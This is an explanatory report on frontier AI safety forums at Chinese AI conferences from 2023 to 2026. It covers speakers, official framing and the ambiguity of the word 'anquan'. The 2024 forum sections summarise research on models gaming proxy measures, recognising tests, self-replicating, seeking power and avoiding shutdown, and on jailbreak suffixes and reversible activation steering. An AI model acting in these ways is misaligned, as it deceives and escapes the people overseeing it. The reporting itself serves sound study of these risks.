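# Frontier AI Safety Forums at China's Major AI Conferences, 2023 to 2026

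## What are these three conferences, and what is a frontier AI safety forum?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, the BAAI Conference in Beijing and the Zhongguancun Forum, also in Beijing, are large annual meetings. The first two focus on artificial intelligence, while the Zhongguancun Forum covers science and technology in general, with part of its programme on AI. Since 2023, senior Chinese and Western speakers at these conferences have also discussed the severe harm that the most capable AI systems might do.

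Those discussions may have helped an AI safety research community form in China, or they may have been mostly diplomacy, a way for the Chinese hosts to show foreign guests and a domestic audience that the country takes the problem seriously. Which interpretation fits better depends partly on who runs each conference and who gets which slot, and partly on what Chinese speakers mean by the word usually translated into English as "safety".

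### The three conferences

WAIC, the largest of the three, began in 2018, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAICA 2026 calls for papers from AI researchers worldwide* (2026) still describes it as an industry event. The foreign ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the ministries of industry, education and science organise it with the Shanghai government, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Shanghai to host pioneering international AI conference* (2026).

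WAIC has grown rapidly. The organisers' report on the 2021 edition, *World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021), counts 142 exhibitors on 5,000 square metres in the conference's first year. For 2026, China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports 1,117 companies, more than 100,000 square metres and over 400,000 on-site visitors. The Shanghai Municipal Government's closing statement, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), adds official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, nearly 160 forums, and 1,568 experts, of whom 432 were speakers from abroad.

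Most of the people in the halls come for business. In the 2021 report, 21 per cent of visitors were software developers, 12 per cent came from schools and universities, and 38 per cent worked in marketing, sales, purchasing or distribution. Those shares are five years old, but the organisers still measure success in orders, and in 2026 they announced 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of intended purchases. Visitors buy tickets, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026). The 2021 report lists partners in four tiers but gives no budget, so it is unclear how much of the cost public money covers.

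This trade fair now includes two other events. One is a diplomatic summit, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. In 2026 a vice-mayor of Shanghai called the combined event China's first high-level diplomatic event in AI. The other is a small scientific conference, new in 2026 and chaired by Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global* (2026) reports that the conference received 282 valid submissions and accepted 57. An analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven calls WAIC a shopfront for China's AI products and its governance proposals, which seems about right.

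The BAAI Conference is closer to a scientific meeting. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, hosts it and held the eighth edition in June 2026; counting back, the first was in 2019. More than 10,000 people attended the 2026 conference and over 5 million watched online, according to Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), a promotional release. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) records its nickname, the "AI Spring Festival Gala", which likens the conference, with its many famous names, to the variety show that Chinese state television broadcasts at the lunar new year.

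Business leaders attend this conference too. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reported that the 2026 guest list had two Turing laureates, eight members of China's national academies and more than 40 founders and chief executives of AI companies. BAAI also uses the opening to launch its own work. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026) describes four new AI agents and a display area where visitors could try them. The government is less prominent than in Shanghai. The senior officials at the 2023 opening were a vice-minister of science and a deputy mayor of Beijing.

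The Zhongguancun Forum is named after Beijing's technology district and is the most plainly state-led of the three. China Daily (2026) calls it a state-level platform for exchange in science and technology. A vice-minister of science and technology presented the 2026 programme to the press, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reported, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang opened the meeting before an audience of about 1,000. The forum also has a commercial purpose, and CGTN's *2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Begins in Beijing* (2026) lists more than 20 matchmaking events for technology deals and over 500 projects open to partners or investors. One of the five days was devoted to AI, with a core forum on open-source AI and six parallel sessions, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

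### The layers of a programme

The fullest English description of how a WAIC programme fits together comes from Concordia AI, which its staff member Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI hosted a frontier AI safety forum at WAIC each year from 2024 to 2026 and published accounts of them in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The main English-language source on these events is therefore also a participant with an interest in their success. It reports carefully and often says that the effect of an announcement is uncertain, but its judgements of importance need a second source wherever one exists. Press coverage is not always independent of Concordia AI. For example, Sixth Tone quoted its founder, Brian Tse, when reporting on safety at WAIC 2026.

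According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), WAIC opens with a ceremony at which a national leader speaks. Premier Li Qiang spoke in 2024 and 2025, and nobody of comparable rank had attended before him. Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time in 2026. The Main Forum follows with the backing of several ministries and is in effect a continuation of the ceremony. Next come the plenaries. There were two in 2025, and the Shanghai AI Lab was among the organisers of the one on scientific frontiers. The lab is state-backed, is led by the computer scientist Zhou Bowen, and builds models as well as studying their safety. The forums proper are the more than 100 themed sessions below the plenaries.

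In *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, New America researcher Samm Sacks notes from her own visit that the layers are physically separate. In 2026 the leaders spoke in a building across the street from the crowded exhibition hall. She writes that officials and academics choose their words carefully on that stage, and that companies then study those words for policy guidance.

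An ordinary forum needs much less backing than a plenary. *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, lists the bodies behind one side meeting on global governance: the office of the WAIC organising committee as "guiding organization", two academic bodies and a United Nations University project as organisers, Huawei as co-organiser, and several UN agencies as supporters. The committee's office lends its name, while others supply the agenda. A safety forum at this level therefore shows that somebody wanted to hold it and that the conference organisers had no objection. Plenaries are scarce and have senior officials on their speaker lists, so a subject that gets one has been approved by people with more at stake.

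The plenary layer is therefore a better gauge of official backing than the number of sessions. At WAIC in 2025, a plenary had safety in its title for the first time, while the number of forums on AI safety and governance barely changed, from 15 in 2024 to 16, by Concordia AI's count.

The opening address is a useful gauge in Beijing too. The summary of Ding Xuexiang's address in Beijing Daily's *Ding Xuexiang and Yin Li Address the Opening Ceremony* (2026) does not mention AI, and comes closest with a general call to deal with social risks and ethical challenges from new technology. Parallel sessions that week may have discussed AI risk, but the government did not choose to make it a headline topic.

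The gauge has limits, because a foreign scientist who gives a warning from the main stage speaks for himself, and his presence shows only that the hosts were willing to have the warning heard. The same caution applies to documents. In 2025 the organisers issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan under the WAIC name, and Concordia AI thought its practical weight uncertain because the central government had not issued it directly.

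The scale does not cover closed-door meetings. Some take place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. A closed-door meeting can matter a good deal and leave almost no public trace, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether one was important.

### What "safety" covers

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from these models, mainly through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means a person uses a model to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Successful alignment would make loss of control less likely, but it would not by itself prevent misuse, because a model that does exactly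 what its user intends could still help that user poison someone.

A frontier AI safety forum is a conference session whose main subject is one or more of these. A session's title alone is not enough to identify one, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains that the phrase for "AI safety" (人工智能安全) covers both harm that AI systems cause and attacks on those systems, such as the theft of a model or its data.

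In official use, the term has a third meaning, control over what models say. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it at least monthly, and guard against 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

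Alex Colville, who wrote that analysis, notes that ten of the 17 companies that made voluntary AI safety commitments in December 2024 had also contributed to these standards. He concludes that the companies probably meant safety in the regulator's sense. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had taken the same commitments as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agree on guarding against catastrophic risk. Colville's inference goes a little too far, since a company can help draft a censorship standard and still mean something else when it promises to test its models. But given the overlap, readers can't tell from the word *anquan* alone which kind of safety the companies meant.

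Other evidence supports the weaker claim. In 2024 Ng, whose employer would gain from the opposite finding, said that Chinese regulation had so far focused on social stability and data security. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), one visitor similarly reported that contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as security and information control. He also reported that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

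A single document sometimes covers several of these meanings. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests AI models and helps write standards for them. Its safety benchmark at first covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. In February 2026 it released a version that gives much more weight to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A company that boasts of its *anquan* score on such a test might be referring to any of these.

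Many sessions are also about privacy, liability and ethics. At the smaller forums Sacks attended in 2026, speakers asked whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. These are governance questions, and some relate to human control, but a session on them does not necessarily address catastrophic harm.

Readers can recognize talk of frontier risk by the specific dangers a speaker names, such as biological weapons or systems that escape human control. A promise of "safe and controllable AI" may not refer to frontier risk. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, points out that "controllable" (可控), a common term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控), which Xi used about AI in his 2026 speech, is narrower, though she doubts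 that even this term shows concern about alignment as foreign researchers understand it.

### What each reading would lead us to expect

If the forums helped to build a research community, there should be evidence of it outside the conferences, such as papers on frontier risk, research groups that keep producing them, paid posts, grants, students who choose the subject, and collaborations that continue after the foreign guests leave. Some of this can be counted. For its 2024 report, Concordia AI collected safety papers on frontier models with substantial Chinese authorship. It called a research group "key" if at least one member was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more of these papers. Such counts depend on the threshold. The list of key groups shrank from 13 to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024 because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria,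 although its data showed more groups taking an interest.

Growth in papers would not by itself show that the forums had an effect, because Chinese researchers had many other reasons to take up the subject after 2023, including the models themselves. Stronger evidence would be a joint paper by people who met at a forum, or a laboratory that set up a programme after a session and gave the session as its reason.

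If the forums serve as diplomatic signalling, the evidence should appear at the conference itself and in the news afterwards. It would include speeches by officials, communiqués, foreign dignitaries on the guest list and wide press coverage. Research would change little if the press stayed away. Evidence of signalling is easier to find than evidence of a community, partly because the organisers publish it, so the diplomatic reading will tend to look stronger than it is.

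The readings are also compatible with each other. On 18 July 2026 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, held a closed-door evening event at WAIC for more than 70 people. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab presented work on safety benchmarks and on a scale for rating how mature a developer's safety practice is. The audience included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere, and science officers from foreign embassies in China.

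## How did frontier risk reach the programme in 2023?

On 10 June 2023, the BAAI Conference in Beijing held a full-day forum called "AI Safety and Alignment". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened it by video link. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had recently left Google, closed it and said he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one.

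Chinese audiences had heard this worry before. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, spoke at the conference on 9 June. He reminded his listeners of a picture he had shown on his last visit to China, about three years earlier, of a landscape where the height of the ground represents how hard a task is for a machine and the rising sea represents what machines can already do. According to a rough live transcript in PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), he recalled that most researchers at the time of that visit expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do every task on the landscape, to take another 30 or 50 years.

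Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, questioned Tegmark on stage. He knew Tegmark's book on the subject and the 23 AI principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. This doesn't show how much time the BAAI Conferences of 2019 to 2022, or WAIC in those years, gave to ethics or long-term risk, so the June 2023 session may not have been the first of its kind. Tegmark thought the concern was old but had only recently become urgent.

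The urgency came from OpenAI's products, ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Tegmark had started an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, and the host who introduced him in Beijing said some of the thousand scientists who signed it were in the room. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The talk *AGI Safety* lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Altman and the heads of two rival laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Tegmark told the Beijing audience that many prominent Chinese researchers had signed too.

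The sentence proposes no policy and does not say how extinction would happen, which is probably why competitors could all sign it. It made the subject respectable, because a conference host could now point out that the warnings came from people building AI.

### The first day: a vice-minister, LeCun and Tegmark

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave a keynote on the morning of 9 June, the day before the safety forum. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, translated a Chinese newspaper's report of it under the title *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*. Wu talked about growth, and expected ChatGPT to start a new industrial revolution, redivide labour between people and machines, and cut production costs. He also expected AI that joins brains and computers to keep producing new forms, including "superintelligence",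 which would be increasingly valuable and disruptive. He ended by calling for international cooperation and "healthy" development.

That report does not mention alignment or loss of control. Wu presented superintelligence as a prospect, and a day later Hinton described it to the same conference as a danger. The vice-minister's attendance therefore shows that the government valued the conference, but it is weak evidence of the government's opinion of the safety forum. However, Wu led China's delegation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year.

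BAAI's own announcements that day were mostly about capability. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* describes the release of WuDao 3.0, a family of open-source models, and FlagEval, a platform for testing models on 84,433 questions. FlagEval scored models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness, so a model could score well and still help somebody make a weapon.

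Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and another Turing laureate, spoke by video and gave the audience a reason not to worry. His argument starts from a flaw he saw in today's language models, which write by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. If each new token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and these errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun concluded that no amount of patching would make such systems controllable, and he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them.

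The formula is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent if a model can notice a mistake and correct it, and many mistakes in a text can be fixed later. LeCun's five-year prediction runs until June 2028, and the leading systems in 2026 are still language models.

He wanted to replace them with a system that plans. It would have a "world model", which predicts the result of each possible action, and a set of cost functions, which score those results. The system would pick the actions with the lowest cost. Some costs would be fixed and act as guardrails that the system would have to satisfy every time it acted.

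Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, asked what would happen if the cost module did not work as specified. LeCun answered that designing the costs would take careful engineering but was "eminently doable", and that one mistake would not let AI systems escape and take over the world. He compared the sceptics to somebody in 1930 asking an engineer whether a turbojet could be made safe. The engineer could not have answered because nobody had invented the turbojet yet, but people now cross oceans on two-engine jets.

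LeCun conceded more to the other side than the turbojet comparison suggests. He said that if superintelligent systems turned out to be language models like today's, "then of course we should be scared". He was confident in a different design, which nobody had built. He also said that parts of its cost function would have to be learned from human ratings, like the reward models used to train chatbots. A guardrail learned this way is only as good as the ratings, so part of the alignment problem would remain in the cost function.

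Tegmark, who spoke next and in person, agreed that people should not trust current systems but disputed the claim that language models have no model of the world. He described a network that researchers had trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. Researchers who looked inside the network still found a representation of an eight-by-eight board with pieces on it.

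His talk, "Keep AI under control", divided the problem into aligning the machines and giving companies and people incentives to use them well. For alignment he recommended mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its answers. Users would at least learn how far to trust a system, and at best researchers would extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as a program with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. A machine could write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He showed how a small network, trained to add numbers that wrap around at 59, had arranged them in a circle like the hours on a clock.

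The clock-face example is far from a guarantee about a system smarter than its makers, which Tegmark offered as a hope. He also tried to recruit researchers, saying that very few people worked in the field and inviting the audience to collaborate with him and apply to MIT. He credited one of his results to a graduate student from Peking University. If the forums did help build a research community, it would probably have started with invitations like these, although that student was already in his laboratory before the conference.

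Tegmark also made a political argument tailored to Beijing. He said rivals race for a technology that brings power but have no reason to race for one that kills everybody, which he called a "suicide race". The pause he wanted would mainly stop "some Western companies", because only they were working beyond GPT-4, so a Chinese audience could applaud it without giving up much.

### The forum of 10 June

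The forum ran from nine in the morning until Hinton's talk at 4.40 in the afternoon, according to an advance notice, LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023). Besides Altman, Hinton, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the notice lists:

- Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of BAAI
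- Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic
- Brian Christian, an American author, whose book on alignment was to come out in Chinese at the forum
- Xie Minxi, known in English as Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI

The notice lists BAAI as host of the conference but gives no co-organiser for the forum. It was a plan, so it does not prove that everyone listed spoke. LongPort's English version gives the forum's title as "AI Security and Alignment", while Synced uses "Safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. The topics show that "safety" is the right translation, since they included the safety of Chinese language models and ways to make large models pursue the right goals.

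Altman began his case for cooperation by saying that within ten years, AGI systems might exceed human expertise in nearly every field and produce more than some of the largest companies do. In Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), he said that aligning such systems is so difficult that it needs the best minds from around the world, and that China has some of the best AI talent. According to Synced, he also argued that people in different countries want different things from a model, so developers need to hear from many of them before they can say what an aligned model should do.

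He proposed international standards that would set the same guardrails in every country, and cooperation that would let each side verify that the other was developing powerful systems safely. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. As a first step, scientists could share technical results on safety while respecting intellectual property. He mentioned work on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

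Some of these proposals are much harder to carry out than others. Researchers can publish a method for supervising a model without much political help, but inspecting a rival country's laboratories would take a treaty or something close to it. Altman said he had no illusions about how hard that would be. He offered little on OpenAI's behalf beyond a plan to open-source more models, and he did not say which ones or when. ChatGPT was not available in China. The speech was part of a world tour, and a couple of weeks earlier, in London, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the bloc's proposed AI law passed, so listeners had some reason to wonder how much regulation he would accept in practice.

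Russell and Yao had different worries. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) quotes Yao as saying that people have to solve their own problems before they consider how to control AI. He said a machine's owner may use it to try to change how people behave, with the intention hidden inside a complicated program. He saw a chance to agree on how to govern AI before anyone builds AGI or an arms race begins.

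Russell complained that AI is not yet a science. Aircraft engineers can show how the shape of a wing and the power of an engine keep a plane in the air, but nobody can explain a language model's behaviour from its inner workings in that way, or fully list what it can do. He did not think that ChatGPT or GPT-4 understood the world, and he considered language models only one part of what AGI would require. He was most troubled that technology companies were competing without apparent restraint and had said they would continue whatever the risk. He warned that humanity could lose control of its future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans.

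Better alignment would help with Russell's problem but might make Yao's worse by giving owners more obedient AI. Yao's concern is easier to reconcile with the official Chinese interest in social stability, but he was talking about powerful owners in general, not simply repeating the official view.

Much of Hinton's talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", was technical. On an ordinary computer, the knowledge in a program or a network's weights survives when the hardware breaks. Hinton had been studying what he called mortal computation, in which a network learns to exploit the peculiarities of a particular piece of analogue hardware. This would use far less energy, but the knowledge could not be separated from the hardware. The work had led him to think that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to believe.

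He expected bad actors to use it to win wars and sway voters. His main fear was that a system good enough at deceiving people would not need a body, because it could persuade them to act for it. He gave the example of a crowd invading a building in Washington because they believed they were saving democracy. He could not see how to prevent this, and left the problem to the young researchers in the audience. His one small comfort was that these systems, because people build them, may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave our ancestors.

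BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, was calmer. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) quotes him as saying that regulating something so unpredictable is a big challenge, but that people are unpredictable intelligent systems too, and ethics and laws have worked well enough on them. The analogy is reassuring only while machines are about as intelligent as people. Laws restrain people because the police and the courts are about as clever as the people they deal with, but Hinton was concerned about machines much more intelligent than us.

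### How the state press told it

The English-language state press covered the conference extensively. Global Times (2023) printed the extinction-risk sentence in full, included Altman's comparison with nuclear oversight, and reported that the conference had focused especially on regulation and alignment. It also quoted Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who called breakthroughs in large models a matter of life and death for human society.

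However, they got a selective version of the argument. Both of the newspaper's reports and Science and Technology Daily include Altman's praise for Chinese talent and Wang's complaint that American hostility stands in the way of global rules. The Global Times reports mention Hinton as a famous name but give none of his reasons, and Russell does not appear.

The treatment of Tegmark is odder. In the PingWest transcript, he praises China's Global Security Initiative, one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy programmes, for mentioning the prevention of AI risk. He then welcomes Chinese leadership so that the world can have a wonderful future with AI "by keeping it under control". Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) quotes the same sentence as far as the wonderful future, then finishes it with a paraphrase about continuing to focus on the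 technology's development. It mentions the initiative but leaves out his point about AI risk.

A hurried reporter, rather than an editor with instructions, may have left out the word "control", and the article's headline is about countering AI risks. Still, Tegmark had come to Beijing to talk about control, and the article omitted the word from his most quotable sentence about China. These reports are also in English, so they are better evidence of what foreigners were meant to notice than of what most Chinese readers saw.

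### Shanghai in July

It is unclear whether WAIC, held in Shanghai a month later, had a comparable forum, or who would have organised it. The record is thin, and people there may have discussed the subject even if no record shows it. Concordia AI (2024) reports hosting a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at the next WAIC, on 5 July 2024.

The Beijing forum's standing came more from its speakers and its host, BAAI, than from officials, who had spoken at the conference's opening the day before. Bloomberg News reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had named BAAI as one of the three front-runners in AI innovation.

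### Why 2023?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 account for most of the timing, because they had everybody talking about AI by June 2023, but they don't explain why BAAI spent a day on alignment. Tegmark said they were why colleagues who had expected to wait decades for AGI were now wondering about the next year or two. Wu also said that ChatGPT had brought general AI closer, but he had no message about catastrophe. His keynote shows that the same products could just as well have led to a conference about productivity.

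The extinction-risk statement appeared eleven days before the forum, too late to have put frontier risk on the programme. The full day of foreign laureates, a Chinese book launch and a speech by the head of OpenAI would have taken longer than that to arrange. The statement did give speakers and newspapers a sentence to quote. Tegmark's letter came earlier and had signatories at the forum, so it may have mattered more to the organisers.

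Officials were interested in AI safety, but their focus was not loss of control. In April the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for services like ChatGPT, which Bloomberg News reported might make platform operators responsible for algorithms and content. In June the State Council, China's cabinet, said it planned to discuss AI legislation later in the year, and Xi had called for more state oversight of AI on grounds of national security. A forum with *anquan* in its title was close enough to this agenda to be safe for its hosts. BAAI could hardly have ignored official opinion, since the science ministry and the Beijing government support it, although Global Times calls it a private non-profit. Their support is a reason to think officials did not object to the forum, but there is no sign that they asked for a day on loss of control.

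The initiative of the organisers and the scientists around them best explains the form the day took, although this is an inference without an organiser's account of how the programme came about. BAAI's chairman and the founder of an organisation that works only on AI safety and governance were both on the list of speakers. The Chinese edition of Christian's book must have been in preparation well before the spring. Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had all been on stage in June, went on to convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) that October with one other person, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

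## What was said at the Shanghai safety forum of 2024?

The best documented session of this kind is the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, which Concordia AI held at WAIC on 5 July 2024. Twenty-six people spoke, not counting moderators. Most summarised published work or argued for a policy, and the talks included very little new research.

Concordia AI put recordings of the speeches on YouTube and published a written account that gives most speakers a few sentences. The account is an organiser's summary and probably makes the day look more harmonious than it was, but it still shows several disagreements.

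Concordia AI had chaired a session with the same name about seven months earlier, in December 2023, at a governance conference run by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Shanghai forum was one of 107 at the conference, according to Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024). Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reports that it held another forum on governing frontier AI there the day before, with a keynote by Andrew Yao (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2024).

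Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened Concordia AI's forum. He cited the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed at the British summit of 2023, China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and Shanghai's policy for promoting its AI industry. He also said the city was exploring tests for large models and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. National and city leaders had spoken the day before at WAIC's opening, where Shanghai's party secretary announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance.

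Seventeen speakers gave prepared talks between the opening and closing remarks. Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, Wei Kai of CAICT and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Lab described technical work. About five speakers reported existing findings or explained how a country or an industry handles AI safety, and the other nine or so made proposals. These last two counts are rough because some speakers did both. No speaker came from a Chinese company that builds large models, but the Shanghai AI Lab, which also builds them, sent four people.

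### Research

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio presented the interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Governments had commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The experts disagreed about how fast AI would progress and how likely the worst outcomes were, but they agreed that developers have various technical methods for assessing and reducing risk, and that these "all have limitations". Methods for explaining why a model gives a particular answer are especially weak.

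Bengio and 24 co-authors had set out some of the reasons in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in *Science* that May. They wrote that developers reward a model for something measurable that only approximates what they want, and the model may learn to satisfy the measure instead. Its training data also can't cover every situation it will meet. Tests catch some of the resulting faults and can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear under a slightly different prompt or after some extra training. A more advanced model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

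In Shanghai, Bengio called for international cooperation, early warning systems, risk thresholds and AI that is "safe by design", meaning that developers build safety into the system instead of patching it later. A risk threshold sets in advance which capability will trigger which response. Thresholds are difficult to apply because somebody has to test whether a model has crossed them, and testing is one of the weak methods. The *Science* paper proposes a large safety margin, so that developers act well before the tests suggest they must.

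Song was more specific about how safety training fails. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model misbehave. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may explain it if the request is part of a story. It may also answer if the request ends with a certain meaningless string, which a program can find by trying thousands of them. Training teaches the model to refuse requests that resemble the examples it saw, so attackers look for requests that are different. Three months later, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future* (Song, 2024), she again stressed that anyone deploying AI must account for attackers.

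Her other subject was activation steering, which controls a model by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Researchers can run a language model on honest and dishonest statements, average the activations for each kind, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. If the honest average were (3, 1) and the dishonest one (1, 1), the difference *v* would be (2, 0). Real lists have thousands of entries, but the procedure is the same. When the model next writes, the researchers add a multiple of *v*, so that an activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and the text should become more honest. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes much less computation than retraining.

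The direction may represent something that merely accompanied honesty in the examples, such as a formal style. Anyone who has the weights can also make α negative and steer the model away from honesty, which matters for openly released models.

Song hoped for designs with provable guarantees, as Tegmark had in Beijing a year earlier. Engineers can prove that a small program never does a precisely specified thing. To prove that a general-purpose model "causes no serious harm", they would first have to define that phrase mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that.

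Song then joined a panel with three researchers from Chinese institutions: Shao Jing of the Shanghai AI Lab, Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. All agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Shao expected the risks to grow in specialised uses such as scientific research.

Yang was worried about future systems that replicate and improve themselves. A model is a set of files that a person with access can easily copy. The danger is that an agent, a model that can run commands and operate other software, could copy itself without help. It would have to access its own weights, obtain space on another computer, move the files there and start the copy. Switching off the original would then not be enough, and people would have to find every copy, as they do with a computer worm. Self-improvement makes this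 worse because the copies could be more capable than the version people had tested.

Song wanted early detection of agents that derive dangerous subgoals from harmless instructions. For example, an agent told to keep a website running has a reason to collect spare servers and avoid being switched off, since both would help it do so. Zhang Zhuosheng argued that agents acting in an open environment need monitoring from within the model, which would require researchers to understand what goes on inside it. In its survey of Chinese research from that spring, Concordia AI had found more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, but relatively little work on interpreting frontier models, the kind of work Zhang's proposal would need.

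Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, divided the risks of AGI into technical problems inherent in the systems, dangers from their further progress, and ethical problems from both proper use and misuse. His remedies included better interpretability, common standards and control of a model's "value orientations". That last phrase, like *anquan*, could also cover control of political content.

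### Testing

Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading American developers, offered five rules for testing. These included checking whether rewording a question changes the answer, and trying both ordinary and hostile use. He also said testers should examine the whole product, since a model with web access can do more than the same model without it. They should think carefully about how much of a test to publish, presumably because developers can train on published questions.

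His other rule was to measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose 20 out of 100 beginners with a search engine can complete a step towards making a toxin, and 22 out of 100 can with a chatbot. The marginal risk is two people in 100. A report without the comparison would give 22. The rule stops testers from blaming AI for what is already on the web. However, small increases can add up if each new model is compared only with the one before it.

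Wei Kai spoke about CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark. In such a benchmark, testers score each model's answers to a fixed set of questions so that they can compare models and track them over time. Wei said that people's understanding of the models lagged behind because AI was changing so fast. In the second quarter of 2024, the benchmark was meant to check whether models crossed "red lines or bottom lines", with particular attention to social ethics. Wei's red lines therefore probably included offensive or illegal content, whereas other speakers used the term for catastrophic abilities.

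A good benchmark score can also be misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a single unsafe reply. Its true failure rate on questions of that kind is very likely below about 0.3 per cent. At a million requests a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose questions at random.

Qiao Yu described the Shanghai AI Lab's research on aligning several agents that work together, and its test sets for models that handle both images and text. The lab was also helping the Cyber Security Association of China write a standard for evaluating the safety of generative AI, and that standard might change what developers do.

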